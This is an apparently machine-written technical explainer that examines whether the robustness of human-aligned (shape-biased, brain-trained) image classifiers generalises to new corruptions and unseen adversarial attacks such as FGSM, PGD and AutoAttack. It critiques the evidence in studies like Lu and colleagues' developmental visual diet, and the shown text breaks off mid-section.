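# Whether the robustness of human-aligned vision models generalises to new data and unseen attacks

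## What are human-aligned vision models, and what would it mean for their robustness to generalise?

A human-aligned vision model is an image-recognition model that researchers have trained, built or selected so that its features, judgements or errors resemble those of human vision. "Aligned" here refers to similarity to human vision, not to human values. Cognitive scientists use these models to study how people see. Engineers are interested in them because several research groups report that they perform better than ordinary models on damaged or deliberately altered images. It is still unclear whether that advantage lasts when the images or attacks differ from the ones those groups tested.

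In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, shifting each colour value by about one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. A person still sees a panda in both versions. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that time, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

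### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, which software usually rescales to lie between 0 and 1. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The outputs of the later layers are the image's features. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe them as positions on a map with many dimensions, where two sheep lie close together and a sheep lies far from a cake. The last layer converts the features into one score per category, and another function converts the scores into probabilities. The classifier then labels the image with the most probable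 category.

Training sets the weights. For each training image, a loss function returns a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The training software computes the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure doesn't specify which features the model learns, so the model can learn to identify a cow from the grass behind it rather than from the cow itself, if the grass predicts the label.

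### Four routes to human likeness

Human-aligned models come from attempts to narrow that choice. One approach is to train networks to rely on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested a standard network on a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. The network classified it as an Indian elephant, whereas people classify such pictures by shape. They then trained networks on restyled images, in which texture no longer indicates the category. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, instead imitate how human eyesight develops. Their models start on blurred, low-contrast, poorly coloured images, which sharpen during training on a schedule based on measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25.

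Researchers score the result as shape bias, the share of decisions that follow the object's shape when shape and texture point to different categories. The score leaves out decisions that follow neither. If a model classifies 45 out of 100 pictures by shape, 5 by texture and the other 50 as something unrelated, its shape bias is 45 out of 50, or 90%.

A second route uses human similarity judgements. People look at three pictures and pick the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, fitted a model to a large collection of such human choices, used it to generate many more, and trained other models to match these choices.

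Brain recordings are a more direct target. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines networks trained both to label images correctly and to produce late-layer responses that match activity in a chosen region of the human visual system. Other groups use recordings from monkeys.

The remaining method uses maps of the image regions people rely on to recognise objects. Volunteers mark the parts of a picture that identify the object, and training penalises the model when the pixels that most influence its answer lie outside those parts.

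Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, use the term representational alignment for how closely a model resembles biological vision. In practice, it is a score for how well a model's internal responses match either human judgements or brain recordings. Researchers can also find aligned models without any special training, by scoring existing models and selecting those that score highly. The different ways of aligning a model have different targets, so success with one does not guarantee success with another. For example, a network could follow outlines faithfully and still miss what a car and an aeroplane have in common. In each case, researchers hope that the features that keep human perception stable under small changes to an image would also make a model stable.

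### Corruptions, shifts and attacks

A corruption degrades an image without targeting any particular model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test set, ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is given later, which researchers call out-of-distribution images. Fog causes a shift, and so does a change of subject matter in clear photographs, as when a model that learned to recognise dogs from some breeds is then shown others.

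An adversarial attack is a search for a change to an image that makes a given model misclassify it. Muttenthaler and colleagues test on ImageNet-A, a set of natural images that researchers often call adversarial because models tend to misclassify them. Nobody altered those images to defeat the model under test, so the results are evidence about robustness to distribution shift, not to adversarial attacks.

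Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference between corruptions and attacks in two formulas. Write $f(x)$ for the model's label for image $x$, and $y$ for the correct one. Robustness to corruption is an average over a set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every permitted change $\delta$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

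Averages can hide rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

### How the attacks work

Any claim about attacks needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The commonest one lets the attacker change every colour value a little. The attacker then tries to solve

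$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. In words: find the permitted change that makes the model most wrong. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, size means the greatest change to any single value, so $\varepsilon = 4/255$ lets each colour value, on the scale of 0 to 255, move by at most 4. A red value of 120 can end anywhere from 116 to 124, and all 150,528 values may move at once. At 3/255, Shao and colleagues note, the change is virtually imperceptible. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and it means little without its budget. Hoak and colleagues attack at 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, far below the 4/255 in Shao and colleagues' main analysis.

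Goodfellow and colleagues use a single weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the sum has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$ increases the total by $\varepsilon m n$. For a 224-pixel image with $\varepsilon = 4/255$, that is about 2,360 times the average weight size. If the directions were random instead, the changes would mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size the total would typically move by about six times the average weight size. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

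Real networks are not single sums, but the gradient does the same service. This time the attacker takes the gradient with respect to the image and leaves the weights alone, which gives the direction in which to push each colour value to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one full step that way:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda picture with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Attackers often run it from several random starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be if it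 uses only gradients.

PGD still needs someone to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes a weak model look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove such choices. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries changes to the image and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein offer the set as a minimum test for any new defence.

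To compute a model's gradients, an attacker needs white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model, including its weights. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send the model images and read its answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes another black-box method, in which the attacker builds a substitute model, attacks it, and then uses the altered images on the real target.

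The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images generated afresh as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst permitted change, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. According to NIST, this slows training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. These drawbacks are a large part of why human-aligned models are appealing, since none of the four routes requires an attack during training. An unseen attack is a kind of attack that developers did not use to train a model or choose its settings. Every attack is unseen for a model trained only on brain recordings, except PGD if the developers used PGD scores to choose among several versions of the model.

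Some defences only seem to work because of gradient masking, where an attacker gets no useful gradient from the model although adversarial images still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies this problem. Masking can happen by accident if a model's scores are so large that the probability of the correct label rounds to 1. The cross-entropy gradient then rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein point out that dividing all the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

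### Four meanings of "generalise"

A claim that the robustness of human-aligned models generalises can mean at least four things. The weakest is that it extends to new kinds of image, such as corruptions and shifts that the developers did not train on. This involves no attacker, and the evidence is the model's average performance on such images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions because testing a model on fog after training it on fog shows little about how it would handle a distortion absent from its training.

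Generalising can also mean that robustness extends to other norms and larger budgets. The $\ell_2$ norm measures a change by the square root of the sum of its squares, so an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 may turn nine colour values from 0 to 255, which exceeds an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. That $\ell_\infty$ budget allows all 150,528 values to move by 4, a change with an $\ell_2$ size of about 6, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget. Neither set of allowed changes therefore contains the other. Within one norm, a model that withstands every change at 4/255 also withstands every change at 1/255, but one that withstands every change at 1/255 may still fail at 4/255.

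Other attacks have no norm limit. Norms are a poor guide to what people notice, since sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes many colour values a lot but barely changes how the picture looks. NIST describes stickers on road signs that mislead a sign classifier, and printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition. These attacks need a different limit, such as the size of the sticker or the requirement that people still recognise the object.

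Finally, the claim can be about adaptive attackers, who know how a particular defence works and design an attack for it, for instance by bypassing whatever hides the gradient. The images and the budget may stay the same. AutoAttack does not settle this claim. Three of its attacks have white-box access to the model's gradients, but it runs the same procedure on every model rather than adapting to each defence.

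Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Good accuracy in fog is an average, so it does not show how a model performs in the worst case. A good score under AutoAttack at 1/255 does not show whether the model would withstand an adversarial sticker or an attacker who has studied the defence. Failures are more informative. Carlini and colleagues hold that robustness within a norm does not imply robustness to more realistic attacks, but that a model that is not robust within a norm is almost certainly not robust to realistic attacks either.

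## Why would human-like features protect against attacks no one trained for?

Adversarial training prepares a model for the kinds of attack it meets in training. The argument for human-aligned models promises more, because it starts from what people see and does not depend on how the attacker works:

1. An adversarial change leaves a person's perception of the object intact.
2. The visual features that people use to recognise the object therefore barely change.
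3. A model that uses only those features has almost the same evidence before and after the attack, so it gives the same label.

If all of this holds, the model resists every such change, whether the attack is bounded in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the $\ell_2$ norm or some way nobody has thought of yet.

### Patterns that predict labels but that people do not use

The argument grew out of an explanation of adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and photographs contain predictive patterns that people cannot see. On this account, an attack fools a model by altering predictive patterns that the model has learned to use.

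Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two categories, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some agreement survives the worst change in a permitted set $\Delta$:

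$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse the feature's correlation with the label. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), robust features usually include recognisable edges and meaningful combinations of colour, while non-robust ones look like noise.

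Ilyas and colleagues tested how much information the non-robust features carry by training models on almost nothing else. They slightly altered each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, until an ordinary model put it in another category, then gave it that category as its label. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled. When the new labels were chosen at random, models trained on it still classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, against 95.3% after normal training. In a stricter version, all the pictures from each category received the same wrong label, so their visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

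Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is more relevant to human-aligned models. They replaced each training picture with an unrelated one, adjusted until its late-layer features in an adversarially trained model matched those of the original. A model trained on these substitutes in the ordinary way, without attacks, had substantial robust accuracy, while one trained on substitutes built from an ordinary model had almost none. Changing the available features had made a model more robust, and they concluded that training models to be both robust and interpretable will require "human priors".

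That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A feature is robust only relative to the set $\Delta$, and the substitutes came from a model hardened against one such set. Extending the result to every unseen attack requires assuming that the features people use are robust under every set of changes that people would disregard. Non-robust features also don't explain every adversarial image, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for images that exploit blind spots in one set of weights. These bugs might remain even if every non-robust feature were removed.

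### From stable perception to stable features

A change too small to see leaves perception intact by definition, but it may still alter something in the visual system.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway for recognising objects. They recorded from 21 sites and, over six days, fitted a model to the recordings, attacked the model, showed the monkey the resulting pictures and refitted the model to the new responses. Changes with an $\ell_2$ size of 1, which people barely notice, shifted the neurons' responses. For comparison, turning a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1.73. At a size of 10, altered pictures drove the sites to about 310 spikes a second on average,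 compared with 216 for pictures from their preferred categories.

The neural sites were still about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but they were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Their measured sensitivity is also a lower bound, because the attacker had only an approximate model of them. These measurements are of single sites, and a brain that combines many neurons could still recognise an object reliably when individual responses change. A network that copies the responses but not how the brain combines them may therefore copy some of the sensitivity too.

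Visible attacks also cast doubt on the same step in the argument. A sticker on a stop sign changes many of the features in view, but a driver sees the sticker, discounts those features and still recognises the sign. A model could share people's features but lack this ability.

### A score that is 99% human-like

Even if attacks cannot alter human-like features, the argument holds only if the model uses no other features. Training a model to match people can strengthen its human-like features without removing the others, and a few remaining ones are enough for an attacker.

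The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. A classifier labels an image by whether a score is above or below zero:

$$s = h + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

Here $h$ is a human-like feature that has variance 1 and that no attack can change. The rest of the score depends on the differences between the $n = 150{,}528$ colour values $x_i$ of a 224 × 224-pixel image and their averages $\bar{x}_i$. Colour values range from 0 to 1, and each weight $w_i$ is either +0.001 or −0.001.

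If the colour values vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the pixel part is

$$0.001 \times 0.25 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.097$$

That is under 1% of the score's variance. Across ordinary images, the score correlates with the human-like feature at 0.995, so this model would do extremely well on almost any test of alignment.

An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can exploit the pixel part just as in the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues describe. Ignoring the few values that are already too close to 0 or 1 to move that far, the score falls by

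$$0.001 \times \frac{4}{255} \times 150{,}528 \approx 2.36$$

An image that was on the correct side by 1 is now on the wrong side by 1.36. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move the score by only about 0.006.

The model is thus close to perfectly human-like on ordinary images and unaffected by noise, but an attack of the same size as the noise defeats it. To withstand the attack at a margin of 1, it would need weights below about 0.00042, and the pixel part would then account for roughly 0.17% of the variance. An alignment test would have to distinguish a model that is 99.1% human-like from one that is 99.8% human-like.

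Real images and networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training with random noise gave little or no protection against attacks. Their classifier of handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, the error on attacked images was 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%.

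### Leftover features in real models

The usual comparison between vision models and brains can't easily show whether real models have features with no counterpart in the brain. It measures how well a model's features predict the responses of neurons, and a model can do well on that test while also containing any number of features the brain lacks.

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used recordings from the IT cortex of macaque monkeys to test how well models predict neurons' responses, and how well the neurons predict the responses of model units. Models that did well on the first test explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, yet often contained units that the neurons could not predict. According to the news site SciTechDaily, the test images were 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 outlines, drawings and other altered versions.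 The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

Prediction between monkeys worked equally well in both directions, which suggests that having recorded too few neurons to predict a large network does not explain the imbalance between model and brain. Muzellec and Kar therefore treat the imbalance as a real mismatch, and divide a model's units into "common" ones, which it shares with the brain and which matter for behaviour, and "unique" ones.

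How much of the variance in a model's units monkey neurons leave unexplained depends on training. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) examined one layer of a network trained on unlabelled photographs. Monkey neurons explained 12% of the variance in its units. A training penalty that concentrated the layer's activity in fewer dimensions raised this to 29%, but the model then predicted the neurons less well.

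People also find much of the remainder unintelligible. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 50 dimensions per model to describe how 162 models group pictures of objects. They then asked volunteers what the pictures that scored highest on a dimension had in common. The volunteers could interpret 96% of the most widely shared dimensions, but only 22% of the least shared. The dimensions peculiar to one model contributed about as much to its overall similarity judgements as the shared ones did, so this remainder is far larger than the 1% in the illustration.

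None of these three studies attacked the leftover features, and a feature that people do not use could still be stable. Some may be sensitive to fine detail, an explanation that Shao and colleagues tested in brain-trained networks. The studies do show that a model can score well on alignment and still have many features that people do not use, which an attacker might exploit.

A model might be vulnerable even if all its features were human-like. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different concepts then have to overlap, so a change aimed at one also affects others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that in small synthetic networks this overlap alone was enough to create adversarial examples, and that PGD found roughly the changes that the geometry predicted.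 In a similar setting, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, measured about twice as much overlap in non-robust models as in robust ones. If large vision models work this way, an attacker could slightly shift a model's "wing" feature through the features that overlap with it, even if the model represented only ears, wheels and wings.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this explanation with non-robust features. Elimadi trained small networks to compress and reconstruct 100 artificial features, of which 30 were strong and 70 were weak and easily disrupted. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. The strong features were designed to be 30 times the size of the weak ones, so the result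 is little evidence about photographs, where the two kinds may not be separable. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the patterns behind robust ones. Training that favours human-like patterns could then also make a model learn the fragile patterns entangled with them.

### Ignoring changes that people notice

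A model can also fail by reacting too little. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied images in which a small change alters what people see but not what the model answers. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, as opposed to the usual sensitivity-based ones.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other because norms measure visual change badly. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, an $\ell_2$ change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model that must keep its label under every change of that size has to label the pineapple a goldfinch. With a smaller budget, the model's label can still change in response to larger changes that don't affect what the image shows. A distance measure that always agreed with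 human labels would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

The researchers tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only dataset on which models had become robust to large changes. One of them edited 50 digits by hand to turn each into a different digit, changing no pixel's brightness by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 88% of cases, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The researchers then tested a model that was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change within that limit. It agreed with people on 12% of the edited digits. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the model would keep the original label even when an edit had turned the image into a different digit.

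Adversarial training had a similar effect. One test used automatically generated images in which changes of at most 0.3 had altered people's answers. An undefended model agreed with people on 33% of these images, while a model adversarially trained against changes of that size agreed on none. These models must therefore rely on robust features that people don't use. One candidate is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4.

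A human-aligned model that really saw as people do would avoid both errors, but it would lose marks on a robustness test if the budget were so large that a 3 could become a 5 and the model noticed. The danger is smaller for photographs at 4/255. The meaningful changes to natural images that Tramèr and colleagues cite are larger. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and one of 25/255 can mislead people who label CIFAR-10 pictures.

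Robust photo classifiers still draw their categories differently from people. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers involved matched people's choices about half the time on the images that targeted it. The average across the four had to be about half, because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two models, but a single classifier that categorised images as people do could have scored higher, and none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in generating the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

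## Do models that rely on shape hold up on distorted and attacked images?

Noise, blur and compression usually spoil an object's surface detail before its outline. A model that relies on outlines should therefore cope better with distorted pictures than one that relies on texture, and the first experiments seemed to confirm this. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made their restyled training pictures from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. According to *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), networks trained on these pictures became more shape-biased and also withstood corruptions better. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measured a shape bias of 0.81 for a network trained on restyled pictures and 0.21 for one trained on the original photographs. People score about 0.96.

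But restyling both makes texture useless as a clue to the category and gives the network a much more varied set of pictures to learn from. Either could explain the gain on corruptions. Mummadi and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* They found a way of altering training pictures that made networks more shape-biased but no more robust to common corruptions. Gavrikov and Keuper treat this as a counterexample to the claim that shape bias causes the robustness, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also allows that restyling may help regardless of its effect on shape bias. The counterexample shows only that raising shape bias is not enough by itself, so shape bias could still help in combination with something else.

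Meanwhile, models were catching up with people on distorted images by other means. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) compared models with people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including noisy photographs, sketches and silhouettes. The best models had reached human accuracy on most sets, but they and people still tended to get different pictures wrong. Some models now outperform people on some distortions, according to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). High accuracy on distorted pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model sees as people do.

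### A schedule of poor eyesight

Lu and colleagues imitated developing eyesight instead of restyling images. Their method, which they call a "developmental visual diet", uses three transforms, all of which leave the object's true texture in place by the end.

The first imitates poor visual acuity with a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The width of the blur, in pixels, is

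$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100 \cdot x}$$

where $w$ is the width of the image and $x$ is acuity as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet from an object to see what a person with normal eyesight sees from 600 feet. At that acuity, the blur for a 224-pixel image has a width of about 9 pixels, enough to wipe out fur, print and other fine detail. At 20/20 vision the width is about 0.3 pixels, which changes almost nothing.

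The second transform deletes faint patterns. Mathematically, any image is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole picture to fine ones a few pixels long. The software calculates the power of each wave and removes all those below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, and $C_t$ is a person's sensitivity to contrast at $t$ months old, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ affects how fast it falls. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and a sensitivity of 0, the picture loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. At full sensitivity the threshold is zero, so the picture keeps every wave.

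The third transform mixes a grey version of the picture with the coloured one:

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}} + S_t\,I_{\text{RGB}}$$

The colour sensitivity $S_t$ rises from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult.

Another setting is the number of months of development that each epoch (one pass through the training pictures) represents. All the networks trained for 300 epochs. At one month per epoch, the 300 months from birth to age 25 take up all of training. At four months per epoch, they take only 75 epochs, so the network spends much less time with poor eyesight.

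Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a small set of photographs and picked three: one that favoured shape, one that favoured accuracy and one that balanced the two. They then used the same settings on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training on ecoset gave ResNet-50, a widely used network design, a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The shape-favouring version reached a shape bias of 0.90, at the bottom of the human range that Lu and colleagues use. They plot its accuracy but don't give the number. The balanced version had a shape bias of 0.83 and lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The accuracy-favouring version improved both shape bias, to 0.70, and accuracy, to 65.0%. Shape bias also rose in all eight other network designs they tried.

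Blur contributed little to shape bias, although earlier work on imitating infant vision had concentrated on it. A network trained with the blur schedule alone had a shape bias of 0.41, compared with 0.73 for the contrast schedule alone and 0.85 for all three schedules together. Each figure comes from a single training run. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the contrast threshold, which removes weak waves. They argue that strong coarse waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones look like texture even when they are coarse.

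In another control, a network was trained on the same levels of blur, contrast and colour, but in random order instead of from birth to adulthood. From about the 20-month point, its shape bias stayed below that of the network trained in the proper order. This suggests that something about starting with poor vision matters, beyond the variety of the pictures.

The shuffled network could also have helped answer the question that Mummadi and colleagues raised, but Lu and colleagues report only its shape bias, so their control doesn't show where the robustness comes from. The shuffled network was trained on the same degraded pictures as the other network but relied less on shape. If it had been just as robust to corruptions and attacks, the degraded pictures would explain the robustness. If it had been less robust, the case for shape, or at least for the order of training, would be stronger.

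### Sixteen corruptions, some of them familiar

The corruption test used four kinds each of noise, blur, weather and loss of image quality, at five strengths. At the higher strengths, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on loss of quality. In a separate test with blurred objects and faces, its accuracy fell at roughly the same rate as that of 20 human participants, while the ordinary network's dropped sharply.

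Some of these corruptions resembled the images the network was trained on. Four were blurs, and its training had begun with blurred images to simulate infancy. JPEG compression discards faint, fine patterns, much as the contrast threshold does, and pixelation also removes fine detail. Both belong to the loss-of-quality group, where the gains were largest. The ordinary network's routine training also included some blurred and grey images, but they didn't follow the developmental schedule. Success on blur and compression is limited evidence that the robustness generalises, for much the same reason that Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions.

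Noise is a better test because it adds detail, whereas all three transforms remove it. The balanced network still did about twice as well on noise. Rain and snow were also new to it. Lu and colleagues found that networks trained with only the blur or only the colour schedule improved on some blurs and on JPEG compression, but hardly at all on noise or weather. Training with only the contrast schedule helped with most kinds of corruption, so the gains on unfamiliar corruptions seem to come mainly from learning without faint patterns.

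That is real generalisation to new kinds of image, but it has a simpler explanation than human-like shape perception. A network that has learned to ignore faint patterns may also ignore faint noise, even if it has learned nothing about outlines.

### Attacks smaller than one step of colour

The balanced network also appeared more robust than the ordinary one when Lu and colleagues attacked both with three gradient-based methods. At the strongest setting of the single-step FGSM, accuracy was 40% for the balanced network and 17% for the ordinary one. Under PGD, the figures were 39% and 11%. Under FGM, which takes one step along the gradient itself instead of its signs, they were 32% and 13%. All three attacks count as unseen, because the training schedule used none of them and Lu and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy and shape bias.

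The attack budgets, however, were tiny. The strongest FGSM and PGD attacks had $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for colour values between 0 and 1, so they could change each value by at most about a quarter of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the attacked picture would round every value back to its original level and remove the attack. Only someone who can feed unrounded numbers straight into the network could use it.

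The balanced network scored about 59% on unaltered ecoset pictures, and PGD removed about a third of that accuracy at a budget of about 0.25/255. The ordinary network did much worse, losing more than four-fifths of its accuracy. But tests of robustness commonly use a budget of 4/255, nearly 16 times as large, and the balanced network's loss at the smaller budget gives little reason to expect it to hold up at the larger one. Raising the budget until accuracy reached zero would have shown how far the protection extends. Lu and colleagues report no results for larger budgets under FGSM or PGD, none for AutoAttack, and none for an attack designed around their training method.

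They also report success against "black-box attacks", but the name is misleading. The three attacks were Gaussian noise, uniform noise and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. A true black-box attack, such as Square Attack, searches for a change that makes the network fail. Random noise is a corruption, and two of these three kinds were already in the set of 16. At the strongest setting, the balanced network was about 50% more accurate than the ordinary one on Gaussian and uniform noise, and about three times as accurate on impulse noise. These results confirm that the network copes with noise but do not show that it resists black-box attacks.

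Lu and colleagues also used adversarial training on other networks, with PGD attacks at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks did well against the gradient attacks, which closely resemble the PGD attack used in training, but did worse than the balanced network on random noise. On strong impulse noise, the balanced network was about twice as accurate. It also matched or beat them on most corruptions, with JPEG compression the main exception, and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train. Lu and colleagues conclude that the robustness gained from adversarial training is largely specific to the attack used in training, while their own method is "a more generalizable route to robustness".

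Their results support this for corruptions but not for attacks, because the balanced network came out ahead only on tests of random damage. A fair comparison would need an attack that searches for the model's weaknesses and that neither network had met in training. A shape-trained network might still do better against such an attack, since adversarial training tends to protect best against attacks like those used in training, but tests with noise can't show whether it would.

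In single runs of the three versions, the accuracy-favouring version was the least robust to most corruptions and to the attacks, the balanced one was more robust, and the shape-favouring one was the most robust. Shape bias and the number of epochs spent on degraded pictures (75, 150 and 300) both rose in the same order, so either could explain the differences in robustness.

### Shape bias across 48 networks

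Comparing networks that acquired their shape bias in different ways makes it easier to tell these explanations apart. Gavrikov and Keuper collected 48 networks that differed only in their training. All had the ResNet-50 design and were trained on ImageNet photographs or altered versions of them. Earlier studies had often mixed designs, and a network's design can affect both its shape bias and its robustness. Some of the 48 networks had learned from restyled or otherwise altered pictures, some from attacked ones, and some by first learning to match different views of the same image without labels.

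They tested each network on ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually hard photographs, drawings and other renditions of objects, and photographs attacked with PGD. They then checked whether the networks ranked similarly by shape bias and by accuracy.

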